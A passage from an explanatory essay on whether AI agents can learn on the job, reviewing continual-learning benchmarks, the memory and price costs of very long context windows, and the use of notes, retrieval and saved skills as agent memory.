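| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole history in context | −5.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats systems built specially to manage memory. The top-scoring system did use plain in-context learning, and the more elaborate methods were often poor value. ACE cost about $63 per full run, twice as much as the top system, for a third of the gain. But the results differ by model. GPT-5.4 learned at least as much with Mem0 as with plain context, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with a notepad. Many of the margins of error also overlap. For instance, the reward for GPT-5.4 with its whole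 history is 20.1 plus or minus 9.1. It is safer to conclude that, in mid-2026, none of these memory methods clearly improved on keeping the whole history in context.

Keeping everything in context is also easier when sequences are shorter. The longest sequence has 120 poker hands, whereas an accountant's first year of work would overflow any current context window many times. Asawa says these medium-length sequences may not have been long enough to expose the limits of plain context, and he doesn't present plain context as the eventual solution.

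The results are also dated, since the 25 per cent figure is for the models of early 2026. Snorkel AI's leaderboard still lists only the original twelve systems, although the site ranks much newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on other benchmarks.

#### Where experience helped and where it hurt

Results differed widely between the domains. In the sales sequence, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad averaged 0.84 per forecast, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 with its memory wiped. Learning was also clear in the radio scans. In the disease studies, hardly any system learned anything. The experts thought the underlying pattern could be found, but the systems seem to have relied on misleading correlations within single studies.

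In poker, five of the twelve systems did worse with experience than without it. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) over the 120 hands, but 317 when it started every hand afresh. An employer should worry more about that result than about a low average, because a new employee who gets worse over her first hundred days, rather than just failing to learn, has to be supervised.

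Some of these differences are probably noise. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without it, and their margins of error for the gains don't account for chance variation in that single run. In poker, GPT-5.4 without memory won between 65 and 142 big blinds, depending on the software around the model. A gain of 20 or a loss of 40 in that sequence therefore means little. The loss of about 200 is too big to dismiss as noise, especially as Sonnet 4.6 also won 317 big blinds without memory in another set-up.

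It is hard to judge how bad 25 per cent of the available gain is, partly because the maximum is out of reach in several domains. A perfect database score, for example, requires answering every question without running any exploratory queries, including the first question, when nobody could know what the tables contain. There is also no human score to compare with yet, though Snorkel AI is working on one for some of the sequences. People might achieve 40 per cent or 80 per cent, which would suggest very different things about how far AI has to go.

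The database test may also exaggerate how much a workplace depends on experience. A real employer could provide a description of the tables on the first day, which would help the system without memory and so remove much of the gain from experience. A briefing could less easily replace experience in the poker and disease sequences, where the systems learned least.

#### Retaining old lessons and acquiring new ones

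A learner has to keep what it already knows (stability) and adapt when things change (plasticity). Asawa and colleagues measure the two separately by looking at when the gain occurs. They count the gain on the first problem after each change in the environment as stability, because only older lessons can help there. They count the gain on later problems, when the system has had fresh feedback, as plasticity. The two add up to the total gain.

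Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the best at carrying lessons across a change, but it adapted to new information more slowly than plain context and Claude Code did. GPT-5.4 with plain context and GPT-5.4 with ACE both learned during each stage but carried almost nothing over to the next.

One failure in the sales sequence illustrates poor retention. A system assessed its forecast of demand for king-size beds in New York as too high, so it flattened the five-year forecast. After the next score, it assessed the new forecast as too low and predicted growth of about 16 per cent a year. It treated each result as a reason to reverse its last decision, although the two results together suggested a forecast in between.

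A system can adapt poorly even when its notes contain the relevant information. By the fifteenth dataset in the disease sequence, one system had notes on the variables that defined 28 of the patient groups. It treated those groups as belonging to another study and gave all 28 the same estimate. Organizing the notes better would not have fixed this, because the system had the relevant ones and misjudged whether they applied.

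The division into stability and plasticity is only approximate. A system that remembers every lesson perfectly but follows an expired one after the database changes will get a low stability score, even though it forgot nothing. The poker sequence is a cleaner test of memory, because one earlier opponent returns at hand 51 and another at hand 96. The sizes of the two parts are also hard to compare, because very few problems come straight after a change. In poker, only five of the 120 hands do, so even perfect retention can't add much to the total.

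### A board game played ten times

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built a test called EBR-bench around a single game, Earthborne Rangers, in which a player uses a deck of cards to explore a wilderness and pursue objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. The test covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which offer 21 objectives and take an experienced person two to four hours. The system plays these five days repeatedly and can take notes. It is told that only its last playthroughs count.

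Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that at the launch in July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same after 30 playthroughs as at the start, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models scored higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

The models made the same kinds of mistakes throughout. In this game, "fatigue" removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when none are left. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue, random play loses 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, so the two models had about half as many rounds per day as the expert. They also tried few kinds of deck, although the best kind might score twice as much as the worst and they could have used most of their playthroughs to experiment. This was partly a failure to explore, because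 even a perfect memory of ten games with the same deck would provide no information about the other decks.

Epoch AI then measured people under similar conditions. It recruited 15 participants from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and let them play for up to 60 hours. Two dropped out early, so the published results cover 13. The best achieved all 21 objectives. The group was small, and some had played the game before, but Continual Learning Bench has no human results.

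#### The card that Epoch AI banned

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, got a perfect score on over half its attempts at EBR-bench, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the page of a researcher who works on the benchmark. The model exploited one card that lets a player avoid most of the trouble with fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card but had not identified how powerful it was. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's main page, explains that the best human player had also relied on the card and that this was a legitimate way to play. Epoch AI still banned it, because it wanted to measure a broad ability to learn rather than whether a model can find "one weird trick".

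Although a good employee might also find a trick and keep using it, the ban makes the test more relevant to the dispute about memory. A trick of this kind fits in a one-line note, while managing fatigue well depends on many small judgements that are harder to write down. The ban also makes the newest scores harder to compare with the old ones. Epoch AI reran several models without the card and found no significant change in their scores.

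Since Astra's release, the best models have scored higher on average than the median person and have occasionally matched the best person. These scores alone don't show that the models learn, because Astra might be better at the game from the start, as GPT-5.5 was compared with its predecessors.

To measure learning, Epoch AI takes a model's better score from the last two of ten playthroughs and subtracts its better score from a run with only two playthroughs, in which it must do well immediately. In July, the differences were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained between 2 and 3. Some models could therefore improve at an unfamiliar game by taking notes within about three months of a report that none could, so the July result is no longer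 good evidence that AI can't learn from practice.

But the improvement may level off quickly. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 playthroughs but stopped in September because the extra practice had little effect and cost a lot. Ten playthroughs, at two to four hours each, would take a person 20 to 40 hours, or about a working week at most, whereas the accountant would still be learning in her second month.

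#### The audit and the comparison with people

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs to review EBR-bench. The auditors found it an excellent game test but a weaker test of learning. They said it "may measure continual learning" but doesn't give models a fair chance to show it. They found that the models filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in place. They suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction and giving them many more playthroughs. They also wanted Epoch AI to use the same compaction method for every model, and to turn off notes or compaction in some runs to see what each contributed.

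Epoch AI declined most of this. It wants the test to measure, among other things, how well models keep their own notes in order and cope with compaction. Turning off both notes and compaction would have made the test impractical, so Epoch AI points to the short two-playthrough runs as an approximation. It let each developer's models use their own compaction method because that is how customers use them. But it accepts that the criticism is sound and that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most that models can learn.

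Both positions are reasonable. Epoch AI's results show how well a model learns with simple software around it, which is what a small firm would get. They are weaker evidence that today's models cannot learn, because a determined employer could do what the auditors suggest. The set-up does affect scores. In August, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three more objectives, when compaction happened earlier, which is as much as most leading models gained from eight extra playthroughs.

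The human and AI gains aren't directly comparable either. Epoch AI can't erase people's memories and have them start again, so it compares their last two playthroughs with their first two. People knew that the first two didn't count, whereas the AI system was trying to score as high as possible in its short run. If people spent their early games exploring, their gain would look bigger than it was. Epoch AI read through the games and found that people made an honest effort from the beginning, so the distortion may be small. Still, a human gain of 8 and an AI gain of 5 wouldn't show that people learn 60 per cent more.

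Another benchmark suggests that Astra can learn quickly within a single session. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments and counts how many actions they take to solve each level. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, counting only the levels it completed. This is evidence against the idea that AI models always need far more experience than people to work something out, but it doesn't show whether Astra could still use the lesson a month later.

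### Whether agents can write their own lessons

A system that takes notes may fail to improve because the lesson can't be conveyed in notes or because the system writes bad ones. Testers can distinguish these causes by giving it good notes written by someone else.

When Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, it tested the models with a strategy guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The guide added between 2 and 3.5 objectives to their scores, which still left them well below the expert. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, and the effect was larger. Text could therefore help more than the first test showed, so that test gives less support than it appears to for Patel's saxophone story, in which even a good teacher's notes don't produce a good player.

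SkillLearnBench's *Leaderboard & Analysis* gives a stronger result in favour of text. It covers 20 kinds of task and uses "skills", saved instructions that an agent can load when needed. The agent solved 10 per cent of the tasks without skills and 74.5 per cent with skills written by people. With skills written by models, it solved about 30 per cent on average, and 39 per cent with the best combination of model and method. Written instructions could therefore supply most of what the agent lacked, but those written by models gave less than half the improvement of those written by people.

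The models' attempts to correct themselves didn't help much. SkillLearnBench describes a drift in which a model that revises its own instructions without new information improves briefly and then gets worse. It also reports that hints from a teacher who has seen the human-written skills lead to lasting improvement, but the averages don't support this second claim. Across six models, the agents solved 27 per cent of tasks after a teacher's hints and 31 per cent after self-correction. The teacher helped all three Claude models but made two of the three Gemini models perform much worse. The clear pattern of improvement comes from one model on one category of task.

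These tasks probably favour written instructions. The largest improvements came in software and office tools, where the work follows a clear procedure, and rigid instructions sometimes hurt performance on more open-ended tasks. This is fairly good news for the accountant, since most of her work follows procedures, but it is weaker evidence about the campaign manager.

### Professional work in five stages

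The tests so far use games, puzzles or short pieces of office work. *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) tests something closer to whole jobs. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations. Each task has five levels that build on one another. In one task, a chip engineer reviews which bug fixes affect a company's processor, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix, gets the security team to approve it, and then writes a notice for customers. The agents work with real files and with imitations of software such as email and Slack.

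An agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3 per cent). Across the 17 systems tested, the median pass rate was 62.5 per cent for the first level and 8.3 per cent for all five.

The scoring would produce a fall anyway, because it counts levels that an agent never reaches as failures, so the fall doesn't by itself show a failure to learn. An agent that learned nothing and had the same 80 per cent chance of passing at every level would finish all five only 33 per cent of the time. The later levels also have more requirements.

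The marking is also strict because a submission fails if it misses any one of a level's requirements, of which there are 27 on average. Work with a 98 per cent chance of meeting each requirement would pass only 58 per cent of the time, if the errors were independent. The probabilities multiply, as in Kremer's model, which also makes the score sensitive to mistakes in the marking. The AI model that does the marking agreed with human markers on 96.9 per cent of individual requirements. If the disagreements fell at random, more than half of all submissions would contain at least one. They probably cluster in the difficult cases, and many would not change the result, but a difference of a few points between two systems is still weak evidence that one is better.

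The CLE Team also reports a gain of 5.3 percentage points, the median difference between two complete runs. In one run, the agent could submit its work once per level. In the other, it received feedback after a failure and could revise and resubmit its work. This difference isn't a learning gain as defined above, because anyone does better with a second try. For Claude Sonnet 5 the difference was 13.2 points, which shows that the model uses a reviewer's comments well within a piece of work, but not whether it would avoid the same mistake on the next piece.

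Testing whether agents improve with experience would require also running them without their retained notes. The CLE Team says that measuring what carries over between tasks would take a comparison like this, with the agent's knowledge reset before each task. Its main results don't include one, since both reported runs let the agents keep their memories throughout.

Even that reset would test only whether experience with one task, such as the chip engineer's, helps with a later one, such as accounting, where one would expect little benefit. It wouldn't test learning within a task, because the agent would still reach level four with everything it had learned from levels one to three. But the exam also lets a tester start an agent directly at a later level, with the necessary files supplied. Comparing an agent that started at level four with one that had worked its way up would come close to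 measuring what an employer wants to know.

*Continual Learning Exam* is good evidence that agents in late 2026 could not reliably complete long, connected professional tasks, but weak evidence about why. The failures could come from poor memory or from ordinary mistakes that would occur in any test. Results also depended heavily on the surrounding software. With feedback and a second attempt, the same six models passed an average of 28 per cent of levels in one agent program, Hermes-Agent, and 17 per cent in another, OpenClaw.

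### What a convincing test would need

One test that could settle the argument about the accountant would compare the experienced system with a fresh copy that has no memory of the job. On the hundredth day, the company would give both the same invoices. The fresh copy should also get the handbook and list of account codes that any new employee gets. Otherwise the testers would mistake the benefit of a briefing for the benefit of experience. Another fresh copy could get the experienced system's notes, tidied up by a person. If it did much better than the system that wrote them, the weak point would be the quality of the notes rather than the use of text as memory.

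Human accountants need to do the same work, as a baseline for the system's gain. Their memories can't be wiped, so the nearest equivalent to a fresh copy of the system is a newly hired accountant. The difference in performance between the new hire and a similarly qualified colleague with six months in the job is an estimate of how much people learn in that time. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether a 25 per cent gain by the system is far below what people achieve or close to it.

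The test also has to cover months of work. Ten playthroughs of a board game can't show whether a system's notes become unmanageable after half a year, or whether it remembers in December what a supplier agreed to in March. A six-month test is awkward because developers will have replaced the model by the time it ends. For some jobs, a company could instead feed the system a past year's invoices, emails and corrections in order, over a few days. The computing would not be prohibitively expensive, given that Opus 5's more costly run through *Continual Learning Exam* came to $721. This works for bookkeeping because the accountant's decisions seldom affect which invoices arrive next. The jobs where memory matters most, such as running a campaign, are the hardest to test because nobody can replay them.

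Finally, the workplace should change during the test. For example, tax rates might go up, a manager might leave, or the supplier might start sending a new kind of invoice. A system that has only memorised the right answers will then fail, and one that keeps relying on its old notes may do worse than the fresh copy. The testers should also bring back some old situations, to check that the system can still apply the old rules after learning the new ones.

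How the gain changed over time would matter more than its size. If the system kept improving for six months and eventually matched the experienced accountant, lasting memory would not be a bottleneck for that job, whatever method supplied it. Memory would look much more like a bottleneck if the system stopped improving after the first week while the new employee kept improving, and if larger models with longer contexts stopped at about the same point.

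## Holding more in the context window

If an AI accountant could keep every invoice, email and correction in its context window, it could work in one endless session and would not need to carry anything over to a new one. Patel describes optimists who propose this, with six months of work in a single window. The proposal depends on how much such a long window costs to run and how well a model uses the text in it.

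### What attention costs

Nearly all language models connect the tokens in their window through a step called *attention*. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The query encodes what would be relevant to the token, the key encodes what the token is relevant to, and the value encodes the information the token passes on.

The model compares the query of token *t* with the key of each token *s* up to that point and turns the matches into weights:

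*w*ₜₛ = exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ / √*d*) ÷ Σᵣ exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ᵣ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of a key and the sum covers every token up to *t*. The weights add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. When a new invoice mentions a deposit, for example, the query may closely match the keys from the finance director's remark, and the values from that remark then dominate the average. The model repeats this in dozens of layers, with several sets of queries ("heads") in each.

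Attention compares each token with all the tokens before it, so reading *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons. A text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the length, so attention accounts for most of the computation on very long texts.

Adding text doesn't change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model saves them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. Each token adds one set, so the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. The model still has to compare every new token it writes with all the stored keys, so replies take more computation when the window is full.

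### Six months in one window

The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and it normally uses 2 bytes per number. That makes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token.

Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or 12 million tokens at 12,000 tokens an hour. (Epoch AI's estimate of 18 million uses a similar daily rate but counts nearly every day of the year.) For 12 million tokens, Llama's cache would take 3.9 TB, enough to fill about fifty processors with 80 GB of memory each.

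Newer designs need far less. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives a figure of 890 bytes per token for its September model, 437 times less than for the company's first one. Twelve million tokens would take 10.7 GB. The saving comes from shrinking every factor in the formula:

| Factor | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
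| Lists per entry | 2 (a key and a value) | 1, which serves as both |
| Layers that store their own entries | 80 of 80 | 4 of 40 |
| Numbers per list | 1,024 (8 × 128) | 512 |
| Bytes per number | 2 | 0.5, plus scaling factors |
| Tokens per entry | 1 | 2 in three of the four layers, 1 in the other |
| Cache per token | 327,680 bytes | 890 bytes |
| Cache for 12 million tokens | 3.9 TB | 10.7 GB |

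The total of 890 bytes per token follows from the model's dimensions. Three layers each store half an entry per token and a fourth stores a full entry, which makes 2.5 entries. Each entry takes 356 bytes: 256 for its 512 numbers, 32 for scaling factors and 68 for a search key.

The last row is hypothetical, because DeepSeek's model accepts at most one million tokens. It also leaves out the model's weights, which take hundreds of gigabytes but can be shared by all users. Users can't share the cache in the same way, so a bookkeeping firm with 200 clients, each with its own six-month record, would need 2.1 TB of cache.

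The 12 million tokens also cover only text, and they leave out the model's own reasoning, which can be long, and whatever appears on a screen. At Epoch AI's rate of two images a second, 1,000 hours of screen recording would be about 2 billion tokens. These would take 1.8 TB even in DeepSeek's cache and 655 TB in Llama's. Saving an image only when the screen changes would reduce the total a lot, but jobs that depend on watching things happen would still be much harder to fit in a context window than bookkeeping.

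### What the savings give up

DeepSeek's single short list is an example of *latent compression*. All the heads in a layer use the same 512 numbers, so they have less separate information. Storing those numbers less precisely loses a little more information, though DeepSeek reports only a marginal effect on performance.

*Sparse attention* reduces the computing needed. A small component called an indexer gives every stored entry a rough score, and the model applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash selects 512 entries, so each token it writes takes only a quarter more computing with a million tokens in the window than with 4,000. An earlier paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports that at a million tokens the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computing per token and 10 per cent of the cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs.

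If the indexer misses an entry, the model can't use it at that step. DeepSeek accepts that selection errors may reduce performance in cases it hasn't tested. 512 entries are plenty for finding the finance director's remark, but an accountant's sense of whose explanations to doubt may rest on thousands of small episodes. The model makes new selections as it writes, so it could work through these episodes in stages, provided it recognises that it should.

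Merging several tokens into one entry also loses detail. In DeepSeek-V4, some layers merge 4 tokens and others merge 128. An entry that stands for 128 tokens is unlikely to preserve every figure on an invoice, so exact numbers have to come from the other layers. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. Before its final training, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a test with long documents, compared with 44.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has a cache four times as large. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many parameters, which may make up for a loss from compression.

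*Linear attention* goes further and replaces the cache with a table of fixed size. In its simplest form, the model updates the table *S* with each token,

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ,

and multiplies it by a query to get information back. Neither the table nor the cost per token grows, however long the text is. The drawback is that old and new information share the same space. If keys have 128 numbers, at most 128 of them can be completely distinct, and beyond that the stored values start to blur. *State-space models* also keep a running summary of fixed size, with rules for what fades.

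*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes tests in which models must find a fact planted in a long text. Several designs that keep a fixed-size summary did much worse as the text grew to 16,000 tokens, and ordinary attention still does better on tests of this kind. The models were small, so larger ones might handle longer texts before their results decline. According to the essay, memory modules that update their own weights while running look more promising.

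Hybrids combine such layers with a few layers of full attention, which restore some exact recall but also bring back a cache that grows with the length of the text. According to *Periscope* (2026), the hybrid Jamba-1.5-Large needed eight 80 GB processors to handle 256,000 tokens in 2024. MiniMax-Text-01 was designed in 2025 to process over a million tokens on a machine of the same size.

### Longer windows and their price

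*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) traces the growth of context windows from 4,000 tokens in GPT-3.5 to 32,000 in GPT-4 and one million in Google's Gemini 1.5. Google offered the one-million-token window in 2024, and one million was still the usual maximum for new models in November 2026. TecAdmin (2026), a trade site that compiles developers' own figures, lists one million for Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, and 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Anthropic's documentation for the previous Claude Fable version (*Claude Fable 5.1*) also lists one million.

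The context windows of leading models grew about 250-fold up to 2024 and have barely grown since. A few models have larger advertised windows, such as Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in 2025 with 10 million tokens, but the main change is that a million tokens has become standard, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, had 200,000. If leading models had windows of 12 million tokens within a couple of years, that would be a break from the recent trend.

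Cache size doesn't seem to be limiting context windows, at least at DeepSeek, which cut its cache to a quarter of its previous size between two models but left the window limit at a million tokens. Perhaps few customers would pay for longer windows, or models use very long windows too poorly for developers to sell them.

Price is an obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for cached input. If the AI accountant called the model 500 times a day with a full window of one million tokens, rereading the cache would cost $100 a day, or $25,000 over 250 working days. With 12 million tokens at the same rate, it would cost $300,000 a year, which is more than most accountants earn and would block full automation. A tenfold fall in price would remove the problem, and cheaper models are already available.

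Caches also expire. DeepSeek guarantees to keep the main part of a stored cache for at least 72 hours, so a system that paused for a week might have to reread everything at full price. A new version of the model would also have to reread everything, since it normally can't use its predecessor's keys and values. Rereading 12 million tokens would cost $96 at Fable 5.2's price, a small expense for a company that does it only once or twice a year.

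While a model is working, its cache sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory placed next to the processor. DeepSeek lists the strain on memory capacity and data transfer among the main obstacles to lower prices. A shortage of HBM raises the price of long contexts in particular, because each one takes up memory that could serve other customers. Developers therefore have a strong reason to compress the cache when memory is scarce. A million tokens take up 328 GB in Llama's cache, about half the memory of an eight-processor machine, but only 0.9 GB in DeepSeek's.

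Even so, list prices have fallen. Fable 5.2 costs 20 per cent less than Fable 5.1 for new input, and TecAdmin reports that OpenAI cut the price of cached input by 60 per cent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. These cuts may be due partly to competition and partly to better engineering.

### Whether models use what they hold

A model can have a fact in its context window and still fail to use it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports scores on two tests with a million tokens of context. MRCR measures whether a model can retrieve particular passages, while CorpusQA is closer to real use.

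| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |

DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but it had little reason to favor Anthropic's model. Retrieval by DeepSeek's own model was stable up to 128,000 tokens and weakened after that. The two rows for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are the most informative, because the text in the window is the same in both. Reasoning before answering nearly doubled the scores, so much of the loss must come from how the model uses the text. Better training could therefore improve performance on long contexts without a new way of storing them.

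In other tests, models lost accuracy at much shorter lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, on inputs of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. In one test, the answer depended on a sentence hidden in a longer text. All three models became less accurate as the text grew, and they did worst when the sentence was near the middle. On a separate set of documents, Jev was 93.5 per cent accurate at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5 per cent accurate at around 20,000, though the longer documents may have been harder in other ways.

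Retrieval was stable up to 128,000 tokens in one test but got worse before 16,000 in another, probably partly because the questions were worded differently. *Periscope* cites earlier work in which losses were greater when the question and the relevant passage had few words in common. *Facts as First Class Objects* used questions that named a drug, its target and the type of experiment, so that only one answer could fit. It found no weakness in the middle of the text, even with 97.5 per cent of Claude's context window full.

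In the accountant's case, "How do we book this supplier's deposits?" is the easy kind of question. "Is anything odd about this invoice?" is harder because it contains no words the model can match to the relevant email from March. Much of what people gain from experience is knowing what to check without being asked.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covers more models, though older ones. All 26 models it tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens did worse at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Part of the decline came from made-up answers. GLM 4.5 Air made up answers about things that weren't in the documents 3 per cent of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12 per cent at 128,000. A model that became more likely to invent a payment as the files grew would need constant checking if it did accounting work.

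Sometimes a model works better with less in its context. In *FronTalk* (2026), models built web pages over several rounds of feedback, and Claude 4 Sonnet did better in later rounds when its context was limited to 10,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the longer context fairly well, so the problem varies by model. Newer models may have less of it, but there is little independent evidence about the newest ones. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks. That is more than its successor's context window holds, so the claim is presumably about work that also relies on notes or compaction.

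### Training at the length that people use

Amodei was explaining losses of this kind when he told Dwarkesh Podcast that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. A simplified calculation with the attention formula shows how this could happen. Suppose one token is relevant and its match with the query, the number inside the exponential, is 10 higher than that of every other token. With 10,000 tokens in the window, the relevant one gets 69 per cent of the weight. With a million it gets 2 per cent, and with 12 million less than 0.2 per cent. An advantage of 17 would roughly restore the original share at 12 million, but training only on short texts doesn't push a model to learn such sharp matches. Sparse attention avoids much of the dilution by discarding most tokens first, which makes it more important that the indexer keeps the right ones.

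DeepSeek's training partly supports Amodei's explanation. In reinforcement learning, allowing contexts of up to a million tokens kept improving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's results on very long tasks. But DeepSeek also trained V4-Pro on sequences of up to a million tokens, and that model's retrieval still weakened beyond 128,000 tokens. Its training started with sequences of 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages, so it may not have had enough practice at the full length. Long contexts may also simply be harder.

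*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that training models on longer windows of text helped only up to a point. After that, they got worse at predicting text and at answering questions from memory. The decline tended to begin when the training window was between ten and a hundred times the average length of the test material. This is a rough pattern from one set of experiments, but it suggests that training everything at 12 million tokens could hurt performance on short tasks.

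Suitable training examples would also be hard to find. To learn to use a six-month record, a model needs to train on records in which something from the first week matters in the last. Long books and programs are common, but complete records of someone's work and its eventual results are much rarer. Developers could generate artificial records for bookkeeping, but doing so for a political campaign would be harder.

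### What a longer window could replace

At 12,000 tokens an hour, a window of a million tokens already holds about two weeks of full-time work. That is enough for many jobs that consist of separate projects. A translator's agency can put the client's glossary and fifty corrected drafts in the window and still have most of it free. A software maintainer's agent can read a moderately large program without relying on a summary. For work like this, longer and cheaper windows would speed up automation and reduce the need for lasting memory.

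If windows reached 12 million tokens without losing accuracy, the accountant's first six months would fit as well. The system could look up any correction it had received, word for word, which is more than a human accountant can do. It would still have to work out what the corrections had in common. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests, without demonstrating it, that in-context learning probably recombines ideas a model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones. If so, a long window would be enough for bookkeeping, where the ideas are familiar, but less adequate for work that requires a new skill.

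Results from Continual Learning Bench are a more direct reason for doubt. The best system tested already had its whole history in the context window but achieved only about a quarter of the available gain, so it needed to draw better conclusions from that history more than it needed a larger window.

A longer window also only delays the choice of what to discard. The accountant's second six months would need another 12 million tokens, and ten years would need 240 million. DeepSeek's cache could store those in 214 GB, but its indexer would have to scan all of them for every token the model wrote. Most of them would come from invoices that nobody will ask about again. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes long inputs from long contexts, since a system can manage its context instead of reading the whole input into it. For the accountant, that could mean leaving the old invoices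 in a database and loading the finance director's remark when a deposit arrives.

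## Keeping notes, files and skills outside the model

A note can record the finance director's remark, but an unstated preference is harder to save. Suppose an AI translates for a kitchen appliance maker. The firm's editor keeps changing "you must return the form" to "please return the form" in letters to customers, but leaves "must" alone in safety manuals. She has never explained this and may not know she does it. Notes can help only if the system notices the preference, writes it down, keeps it, finds it again, applies it and revises it when things change.

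### One preference from first sign to revision

The system receives each edit in a different session, and a single edit looks like a matter of taste. It can find the pattern only if something saves the edits before anyone knows they matter. If it misses the pattern, the editor makes the same correction every week and the notes contain nothing about it.

If the system does notice, it may write the wrong rule. "This client prefers 'please'" is too broad, because the system will eventually apply it to a safety instruction and write "please disconnect the power before cleaning" in a manual. The system in *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) has some precautions against this. It writes one rule per case, in the form "when this happens, do that", and only after the case has ended, so that a confident mistake in mid-conversation doesn't get into the notes. If the only feedback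 is that it failed, it is allowed to record what to avoid but not what to do instead.

A correct note can change or disappear in storage. For example, software that tidies stored notes may merge it with a note about another client. An employer can detect this by comparing the current notes with an earlier copy, if someone kept one.

A note may stay in the store but never return to the context window. A search for notes relevant to a letter about a late refund may miss one about "must" and "please" because they share no words, and the note may rank lower in searches as the store fills up. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls this "functional forgetting". When it happens, the session log shows that the model never received the note.

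The model may also receive the note and write "must" anyway. This is the easiest failure to identify, because the draft contradicts text in the same context window.

Finally, the client may hire a new editor who likes the formal style. The system then has to revise its notes, or it will keep writing "please" despite her corrections. But if it revises them too readily, it will drop a good rule after one exception.

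*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes four checks on a stored item: whether it still exists, whether the system can reach it, whether the system uses it, and whether using it improves the result. These checks would locate many of the faults above. But they apply only to items already in the store, so they can't reveal a preference the system never detected.

### Retrieval, instruction files, skills and summaries

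In *retrieval*, a program searches the store and puts the best matches into the context window. Simple searches rank documents by the words they share with the query, while others compare meanings. The banking tasks in the τ-bench benchmark give a rough idea of how much agents could gain from better searching. In these tasks, an agent serves simulated customers and has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. According to Tablan and colleagues, the leading models succeed about 25 per cent of the time. When testers put the right documents straight into the context, the best models succeed only about 40 per cent of the time, so even perfect searching would not prevent most of the failures.

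The software loads the whole of an *instruction file* at the start of every session, so nothing has to be searched for. This works well for a few rules that always matter, such as the client's spelling conventions, but badly for a thousand small preferences, since each takes up space in every session, relevant or not. People write many of these files, but some systems, such as ACE, maintain a similar playbook themselves.

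*Saved skills* helped a great deal in SkillLearnBench when people wrote them. Skills can include code as well as instructions, and code leaves less for the model to misapply. A script that compares a translation with the client's glossary works the same way every time, though a script that checks the tone of a letter is much harder to write.

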